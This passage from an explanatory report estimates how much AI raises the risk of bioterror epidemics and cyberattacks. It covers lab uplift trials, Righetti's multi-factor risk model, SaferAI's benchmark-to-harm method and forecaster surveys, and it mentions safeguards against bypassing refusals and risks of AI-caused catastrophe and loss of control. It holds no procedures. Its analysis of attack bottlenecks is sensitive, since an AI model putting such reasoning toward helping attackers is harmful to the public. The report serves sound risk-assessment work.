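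Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to wrong advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, likewise told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. If they are right, newer models have narrowed the gaps caused by wrong advice and by users who do not know how to ask.

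Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the model group, about 1.8 times the control group's 18%. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better at lab work.

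Perfect advice on DNA assembly alone could not have raised the share of the model group completing all three core tasks above 18%, or 2.8 times the control group's rate, because only 18% succeeded at virus production. For a larger effect, models would also have to improve the physical work, for instance by diagnosing problems from photographs or by saving enough time on one task to allow more attempts at another. Whether 2026 models do this is an open question. Replaying old conversations cannot answer it, because participants who got better advice would have asked different questions afterward.

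Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were in the laboratory, and six months passed between the last session and publication. METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. It adds that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Developers cannot do that with models that anyone can download.

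A larger trial with novices would still not show how much models help trained people. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, the accuracy of the experts' written answers improved by 0.88 points out of 10 and that of the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Together with the red-team findings, this suggests that people who already know the field may benefit more from a model. No published trial has compared experts' laboratory work with and without models. According to METR's essay, such trials are essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

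## How does a test result become a yearly probability?

A laboratory trial can show that more people complete a task with a model than without one, but not how often anyone would use that ability to start an epidemic. To get from a test result to a yearly risk, analysts break a catastrophe into the steps that would all have to succeed, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates.

### Multiplying the steps

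Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt to start an epidemic. That person has a 5% chance of producing a working virus. Someone who has produced one has a 20% chance of getting past the police and other practical obstacles, and a virus released after all that has a 20% chance of spreading widely. The yearly chance of an epidemic is

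10% × 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.02%

or one in 5,000. If a model triples the chance of producing the virus, the total also triples, to 0.06%. If the model also doubles the chance of getting past the obstacles, the total reaches 0.12%. And if word gets around that the task has become easier, so that an attempt is twice as likely, it reaches 0.24%. The risk is then twelve times what it was, although no single step became more than three times as likely to succeed.

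Now suppose the virus has only a one in a million chance of spreading. The starting risk is then one in a billion a year. The same three changes still multiply the risk by twelve, but they add only 11 in a billion, because almost every attempt still fails at the last step.

How often attackers already pass a step also limits how much a model's help with that step can raise the total probability. If they pass it 80% of the time, a model that got them through every time could raise the total by only a quarter. If they pass it 1% of the time, such a model could in principle raise the total a hundredfold. It therefore makes sense to test models on the steps where attackers usually fail.

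The chance used for each step has to be the chance for people who have passed the earlier steps, which may be much higher than for people in general. If one attacker in ten is skilled enough to always pass two steps, and the other nine always fail both, each step has a 10% pass rate. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but 10% of attackers get through because the same people pass both steps.

Attackers may also have several routes to the same goal. If either of two independent routes is enough, and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. Closing one route only reduces the attackers' chance of success to 10%.

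Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed for his report on bioterrorism compared the real obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. They thought that some people can already get past any given technical step, and that some attempts would still fail if one were removed.

### Six factors and where they come from

Righetti applies this kind of calculation to individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths. He leaves out governments, larger organisations and non-contagious diseases such as anthrax. He multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to attempt an attack, the share who could make the virus, the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles, the chance that such a person tries in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number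 of deaths if it does.

He estimates the number of people from American statistics on degrees. US universities award about 2,600 doctorates a year in laboratory biology. He multiplies that by 16 to count 16 years of graduates, by 60% to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world, which gives roughly 90,000 people. After checking against other sources, he settles on 150,000. His two other groups are the 20 million people with only a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject (science graduates, for short) and 200 million others.

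The share who could make the virus is much harder to estimate. Righetti used influenza as the standard of difficulty and compared several kinds of evidence. In an earlier study, twelve experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggested 0.02% and 13%, respectively. Righetti chose 1% for the graduates and 20% for the PhDs, with 90% credible intervals (ranges he thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 0.1–4% and 5–50%.

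Those percentages allow for attackers giving up. Righetti estimates that of attackers who put in a month of work, 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. According to the survey, a science graduate's chance of success is 0.8% after three months but 7% after a year, so the few who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes. A model that helped only these people would not improve most would-be attackers' chances. To raise the overall rate by much, it would have to enable novices to succeed within three to six months.

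The practical obstacles include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. If an attacker has a 30% chance of failing at each of these four, the chance of overcoming them all is 0.7^4, or 24%. In one database, 10 of 48 past attempts by individuals to acquire biological agents succeeded, a similar rate of 21%. Righetti puts the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles at 26% for science graduates and for the third group, and at 65% for the PhDs, who can more easily pass off their work as legitimate.

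Righetti has the least evidence about how many people would try. Past cases suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, counting those in which someone might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. Publicly known attempts to assassinate American presidents occur about ten times as often relative to population, and he suspects that many biological plots never become public. His figure of 0.03 per million lies between the two rates.

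He estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that the release then starts one. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He bases the sixth factor, the number of deaths, on past natural epidemics. He uses an average of 2.5 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million, so nearly all the epidemics in his calculation would be catastrophes by the usual threshold of 100,000 deaths.

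### Redoing the sum

Righetti then imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months by ten percentage points. The Active Site trial found no such gain from mid-2025 models. The imagined system also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

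The first test result raises the graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. Righetti assumes that there are no safeguards and that such a system would also help the other two groups. He also assumes that science graduates and the third group would become twice as willing to try, because people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable. Arrows in the table mark the numbers that change.

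| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who get past the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to attack | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
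| Expected releases a year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row adds up to 0.0079 expected releases a year without the system and 0.0564 with it. One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the risk is about 0.16% a year before and 1.1% after. (Strictly, these are expected numbers of epidemics, but while the numbers are this small they are almost the same as the chance of at least one.)

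Righetti's totals are 0.15% before and about 1.0% after. They differ slightly from the hand calculation because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each total is the middle result. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of results gives the credible interval, which runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before and from 0.15% to 13% after.

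Righetti's summary table labels the factor in the third row above as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", with values of 67%, 33% and 33%. If that label is right, the calculation gives 0.17% before, which fits his total, but 2.4% after, which is more than twice his total. If the same values are instead the shares who get through, the results are 0.17% and 1.4%. His detailed section on this factor makes clear that it is a success rate and gives the values in that row, 65%, 26% and 26%, which come closest to his totals. That section also mentions a success rate of 50% for novices, but using it would put the risk with the system at nearly 2%.

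Better attack plans do not change this row. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus today must be unusually capable, and so would also be good at dealing with the police and suppliers. If a model let less capable people through the laboratory stage, they would do worse at the next one. He assumes that the model's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

### What the trial result contributes

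Changing the factors one at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the trial result. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises, from 1% to 11%, the yearly risk goes from 0.16% to 0.47%. Adding the laboratory gains for the PhDs and the third group raises the risk to 0.68%. Doubling the willingness to try accounts for the rest of the rise to 1.1%.

The measured result therefore contributes about a third of the increase, and the assumption about willingness, which no laboratory trial tests, contributes nearly half. Doubling willingness has a large effect only because more people have also gained the skill. Without that gain, it would raise the risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%.

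The calculation also implies that each additional percentage point of science graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk, or 0.06 if their willingness to try has doubled. In an invented example, last year's models had already raised the share to 8%, willingness had already doubled, and a new model raises the share to 11%. The new model then adds about 0.19 percentage points to the yearly risk, a fifth of the increase that Righetti calculates for the whole change.

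The rate could be lower in practice, because Righetti applies the trial's full ten-point gain to attackers, and trial participants have reasons to stay that attackers may not have. If the gain applied only to the 32% of attackers who last three months, the graduates' success rate would rise by about three points instead of ten, and the yearly risk with the system would be 0.7% rather than 1.1%.

In the simulation, the number of people able to attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are science graduates and others, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try than the PhDs. In the hand calculation, the PhDs account for 74% of expected releases before the change, and the graduates account for 61% afterwards.

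The intervals for 0.15% and 1.0% overlap, but that doesn't mean the system might make no difference, because most of the uncertain factors enter both estimates. If everyone were ten times less willing to attack than Righetti thinks, the risk would go from about 0.016% to 0.11%. It would still rise sevenfold, but the increment would be 0.1 percentage points rather than one. The ratio depends mainly on the factors that the AI system changes, while the increment also depends on all the others. Righetti's interval for the increment runs from 0.1 to 10 percentage points.

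### Deaths and the difference between a median and an average

Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year before the change (interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 after it (interval 1,200 to 305,000). The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year at the value American government agencies place on a life.

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, not 2,000. The lower figure is the median of the simulation's results. Expected deaths usually means the average, which a few very bad combinations of factors pull far above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, as products of uncertain factors often do, Righetti's intervals imply averages about four times as high as his medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year before and 58,000 after. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

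Severity matters even more in another scenario, in which AI or other technology also helps discover new viruses. Righetti raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The yearly risk rises only slightly further, from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% a year before the change (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% after it (0.1% to 3.3%). This sixfold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but starts from a lower risk. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 before the change and 8,000 after it.

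Their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning. He also advised them to spend about five hours on the task. He acknowledges that giving people more information can also anchor them to his numbers. But he tried to include specialists who disagreed with one another, and he didn't know the superforecasters' views when the Forecasting Research Institute recommended them.

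The medians also don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. For some factors, one reviewer's interval lay entirely below another's. The reviewers' median intervals spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people able to attack, a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a factor of a thousand for expected deaths. The intervals widen because each step adds its own uncertainty.

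The specialists' answers also show why comparing medians can be misleading. Their median estimate of the risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median can come from a different person, so the difference between two medians may not match the change any one specialist expected.

GovAI's web summary of Righetti's work gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, along with about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion in damage. The full report gives the same percentages as the reviewers' medians. The full report is the better source for Righetti's own estimate because the factors it lists reproduce its totals.

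### From benchmark scores to damage

Righetti starts from the result of an imagined trial, but developers can more easily run a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a score, on every new model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps for turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and developed the method by applying it to cyberattacks.

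The researchers first choose attack scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and the categories they considered give 560 possible combinations. They narrow these down by looking at which attacks are common, plausible and likely to become easier with AI.

They then divide each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the chance of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then running malicious software there.

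The third step is to use records of past attacks to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data.

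Next, Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks as a proxy for what a model can do. They consider uplift studies and red-team exercises more comprehensive, but these are expensive and soon out of date, whereas benchmarks are cheap and anyone can rerun them on the next model.

The fifth step links scores to risk by asking experts. For each factor, an expert sees a benchmark task and estimates what the factor's value would be if that task were the hardest one a model could reliably do. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts work alone first, then discuss their answers and estimate again. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), is meant to reduce overconfidence while keeping the experts' first judgements independent.

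Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so it does not mix one person's view of the attackers with another's of the defences. The output is a distribution of yearly damage at a given benchmark score. To estimate what a new model adds, an analyst can compare the damage at its score with that at the previous model's score, without consulting the experts again.

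### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench tests models on vulnerabilities in real software. The best results it uses for late 2025 are 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

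At that level of ability, unrestricted access to AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. If models could reliably do all the tasks on both benchmarks, the estimates would be much higher still. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently favour either beginners or skilled attackers.

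Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their caution makes sense given how they obtained the estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One scenario alone, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different imaginary experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

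In the ransomware scenario, where the language model could be compared with human experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the same happened in the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low. The language model also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could do a harder task than from one that could do only an easier task, which makes no sense because the more capable AI could do both.

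The human experts also had trouble. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that part of the difference may be mathematical, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

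### From yearly damage to thresholds

Developers and regulators could use such estimates to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SaferAI method to look for minimum thresholds that could apply to every company. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without AI, then subtracts the result without AI from the result with it.

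Small changes also compound in this calculation. In an invented case, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5 million in damage per success cause $100 million in damage a year. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, 3% of 1,500 attempts succeed and the damage rises to $225 million.

Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how people get access to the model. They multiply the harm that AI enables by 1 when a developer offers public access through its own servers, and by less when only trusted users have access. The multiplier may be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The same test score can therefore mean different risks depending on how a company releases the model. The multipliers and the other settings in their cyber calculation are illustrative assumptions, and the researchers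 consider the evidence for this adjustment the weakest.

The baseline for cybercrime is uncertain too, even though attacks happen constantly. Anterola and colleagues estimate losses of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. For the same uplift, using the FBI figure as the baseline would give about a thirtieth of the added harm.

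More importantly for catastrophic risk, a yearly total is little help in estimating the chance of one enormous event. The FBI's figure covers 859,532 complaints, with an average loss of about $19,000. If AI increased $500 billion of such damage by a tenth, it would add $50 billion a year, possibly without any single incident large enough to be a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues point out a similar mismatch with California's law, which counts the damage from a single incident.

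### Which inputs decide the answer

The SaferAI method may miss the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates total harm when rare extreme events cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately. Righetti's method suits catastrophes better in this respect, because every outcome he counts is an epidemic.

Righetti attributes the wide interval for today's risk mainly to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would attack and how bad the worst epidemics could be. His estimate of the risk with AI depends heavily on the combination of science graduates' skill and willingness to attack. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he raises only their laboratory success rate, even to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness, to one per million. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000.

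The most influential judgements in the SaferAI method link a benchmark task to real attacks. If a benchmark does not resemble what attackers do, the experts must guess the connection, and a higher score may mean little. Most of the disagreement comes from estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

Easier attacks may attract more attackers, and neither method handles this well. The SaferAI simulation does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues say they would expect a link and ask experts to consider it when estimating the number of attackers. Righetti adds the effect by hand, doubling people's willingness to try. Leaving it out would reduce his estimate of the risk with AI from 1.1% to about 0.7%, so this choice about the calculation's structure changes the estimate more than many possible trial results would.

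It is also unclear how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show where a model makes a difference. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed chain will leave out some ways an attack could happen, which an expert answering a broader question might have considered. Experts may also imagine different attacks when estimating different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could really occur.

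For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold. This does not strictly contradict Righetti, who gives a best guess with a wide interval and says that his report does not itself make any decision. A threshold that regulators enforce needs stronger evidence than an estimate that helps them decide whether to look further. For example, if a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that added half a percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic, Righetti's best guess would be above the limit, but the lower end of his interval would be well below it.

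The cyber estimates could be corrected fairly quickly by comparing them with actual losses. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted ten times as much damage and losses then stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the model. Biological estimates can't be checked this way within a useful time, because even at a risk of 1% a year, there is an 82% chance of going 20 years without an epidemic of the kind Righetti describes.

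## What increments do forecasters and researchers give?

Since events won't settle the question soon, several groups have asked panels to estimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues note that biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred, without the decades of incident reports available to cybersecurity experts. For an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, the main published estimates of the added risk range from about 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points a year. These estimates are conditional on AI reaching some level of ability, and none is for a particular model.

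### The 2025 survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026.

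The median expert put the risk at 0.3% without any such assumption, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting. That is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and superforecasters gave much the same answers. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If it killed 2.5 million, the average Righetti uses, the increase would mean 30,000 more.

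These are conditional forecasts, which are not quite the same as estimates of what AI would cause. If AI matched virologists by early 2026, AI in general would also have advanced faster than the participants expected, and other things might have gone differently too. Some of the 1.2 points may be due to those wider differences.

The answers are also not very consistent. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That is lower than the 1.5% for a good score on a written test, although making a virus is much closer to an actual attack. The gap is small and may be noise, but experts with a settled view of how ability affects risk would probably have given the virus scenario a clearly higher risk.

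The participants thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The institute asked them to suppose that developers kept frontier models off public download and protected them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Under those conditions, the median for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, so about nine-tenths of the increase disappeared. The estimate assumes both the model safeguards and the DNA screening, so it does not apply if a developer lets anyone download a frontier model.

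### When the abilities arrived

Most participants expected AI to reach the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, a few months after they answered, OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team on the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the survey then implied that the yearly risk had risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, after o3's result, the median forecast for a slightly broader event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The new panel may simply have been less worried, and developers had added some safeguards in the meantime. A simpler explanation is that the first panel expected an AI with such a score to be far more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be. In the Active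 Site trial, novices with o3 did no better overall than those with only the internet.

### The 2026 follow-up

The second panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked them to predict how many novices would complete its three core laboratory tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

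| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they find the work easy themselves. They also expected models to make the smallest proportional difference, 1.3 times compared with the superforecasters' 2 times, which was closer to the actual difference. The groups are small, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant.

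The same people estimated the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters had expected 27% and saw 5.2%, but they lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak less than that difference might suggest. They cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus much more sharply. Evidently, most of them did not think the risk of an outbreak depended mainly on what novices could do.

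### Why risk rises less than skill

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if someone repeated the trial with newer models and got a different result. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with models completed the tasks. It was 0.7%, a little more than double, if 25% did, compared with 5% of those without models. If 50% of the novices with models did, it was 1.3%.

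These three answers lie close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (percentage of novices who succeed)

The line gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Three rounded medians are weak evidence for any formula, but this one suggests a reason for the gap. About 0.2 points of the original 0.3% would remain even if no novice could do the work, because the panel's definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents and did not exclude governments or trained biologists, who don't need a chatbot to teach them basic laboratory work. Only the other 0.1 point grows with novices' skill. Multiplying it by five adds 0.4 points, for a total of 0.7%.

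Obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police, shrink the increment but not the ratio, so they do not by themselves explain the gap. The ratio falls only if the newly skilled people are less likely than the others to try or to succeed at the later steps, as Righetti assumes, or if part of the risk has nothing to do with them. Murray and colleagues similarly say of their own method that asking experts to estimate AI's effect on how often people attempt an attack adds little when something other than a model's ability limits the number of attempts.

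In Righetti's calculation, each percentage-point increase in the share of able science graduates adds 0.03 points if their willingness to try stays the same. The panel's 0.02 is not far from that, but the two figures are not fully independent because Righetti took some of his success rates from the institute's 2025 survey.

After seeing the trial's result, the panel expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. On the straight line, a rise from 5% to 11% adds about 0.12 points to the yearly risk. The larger increments therefore apply to a jump in novices' skill that the forecasters did not expect this decade. But they have been wrong in both directions. AI passed the written test at least five years earlier than most of them expected, then helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected.

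### One panel, several answers

Forecasters in the 2026 study disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial's result also disagreed widely about the risk. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

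When answers are this far apart, the panel's estimate depends heavily on how an analyst combines them. Suppose five people give 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%. The mean is 1.26%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 5% answer. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.11%. An analyst could report any of the three as "the panel's estimate", and the highest is more than eleven times the lowest.

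The published quartiles give a rough lower bound on the real panel's mean. If the top quarter of forecasters said at least 1% and the next quarter at least 0.3%, the mean is at least about 0.33%. The quartiles give no useful upper bound. If one of the 77 forecasters answered 50%, that answer would add 0.65 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the median, and leave the median almost unchanged.

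There is a good argument for using the mean. Someone who gives each forecaster an equal chance of being right should act on the average of their probabilities, because a one in five chance that the risk is 5% makes the risk at least 1%. The mean also suits increments, since the average of everyone's increases equals the increase in the average, which is not true of medians. But one careless answer can dominate the mean, and people unused to tiny probabilities may write 1% when they mean "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute's choice of the median guards against this, but the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, which could make a large difference to estimates of expected deaths.

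In a much bigger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year. The annual figure is about 16 times the median for a human-caused epidemic. Most of the difference is probably because the survey asked about a broader event, which could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, and could come about in many ways. Comparing a mean with a median probably also widens the gap.

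Those answers are also high enough to warrant caution. Even with practical measures to reduce the risks, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, 5% for each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but many participants probably had something milder in mind than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs and do not treat them as calibrated frequencies.

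### 100,000 expected deaths a year

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made one of the highest estimates for biological attacks. He thought releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation once the models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. His baseline is a world where equally capable models already exist, but only behind good safeguards.

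Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks the releases would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total of 100,000. Reaching that total with pandemics of that size would take an increase of 0.33 percentage points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more".

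Worse pandemics could account for the rest of Greenblatt's total. If the increase is 0.15 points, the average pandemic would have to kill 67 million people to reach it. This would happen if nine in ten pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 400 million. That is 5% of today's population, about the same share as the highest estimates for the 1918 influenza. Greenblatt says that the deaths would come disproportionately from the worst events, and that one attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. His total is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on a tail of extreme events that he does not quantify.

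Greenblatt disagrees with Righetti more about severity than probability. Righetti's increment of roughly 0.9 points a year is several times as large as Greenblatt's, but it covers much smaller epidemics. The upper end of Righetti's range is 10 million deaths, a third of Greenblatt's typical case. An estimate of only the chance of "an epidemic" would not show this difference.

Grilo calculated that the 100,000 deaths would add 4.2% to the roughly 2.4 million a year that he expects from epidemics generally. He said he had little idea whether the estimate was too low or too high. Greenblatt called it quite uncertain, because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep AI under control, and he considered loss of control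 the much larger danger.

### Estimates for much larger catastrophes

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended strongly on how fast AI advances before 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

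| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The difference between the scenarios also covers several generations of models from many developers. If the 0.92 points were divided equally among a dozen frontier models, each would account for less than 0.08 points.

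Such an event would kill at least 800 million people, so even a small increase in its probability adds many expected deaths. An extra 0.92 percentage points by 2030 adds more than 7 million expected deaths, or well over a million a year, which is at least ten times Greenblatt's figure. The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

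The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduces a dashboard with the newest estimates, which are the medians of forecasts by four frontier AI models. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The first two figures imply that the average yearly risk after the first twelve months, through 2030, is about fourteen times as high as during them.

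The dashboard also comes closer than the other surveys to estimating what a better model adds. Each AI forecaster first predicts the highest score any model will have reached six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of its prediction, which means somewhat faster progress than it expects. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises from 0.47% by a factor of 1.42, or about 0.2 percentage points.

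It is unclear whether such forecasts deserve trust. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but success on resolved questions is weak evidence about events that have never happened. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some participants in its workshop worried that nobody has validated the use of AI in place of human experts. It adds that groups of human experts also disagree, which leaves no firm standard for checking the AI forecasts.

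### The increments side by side

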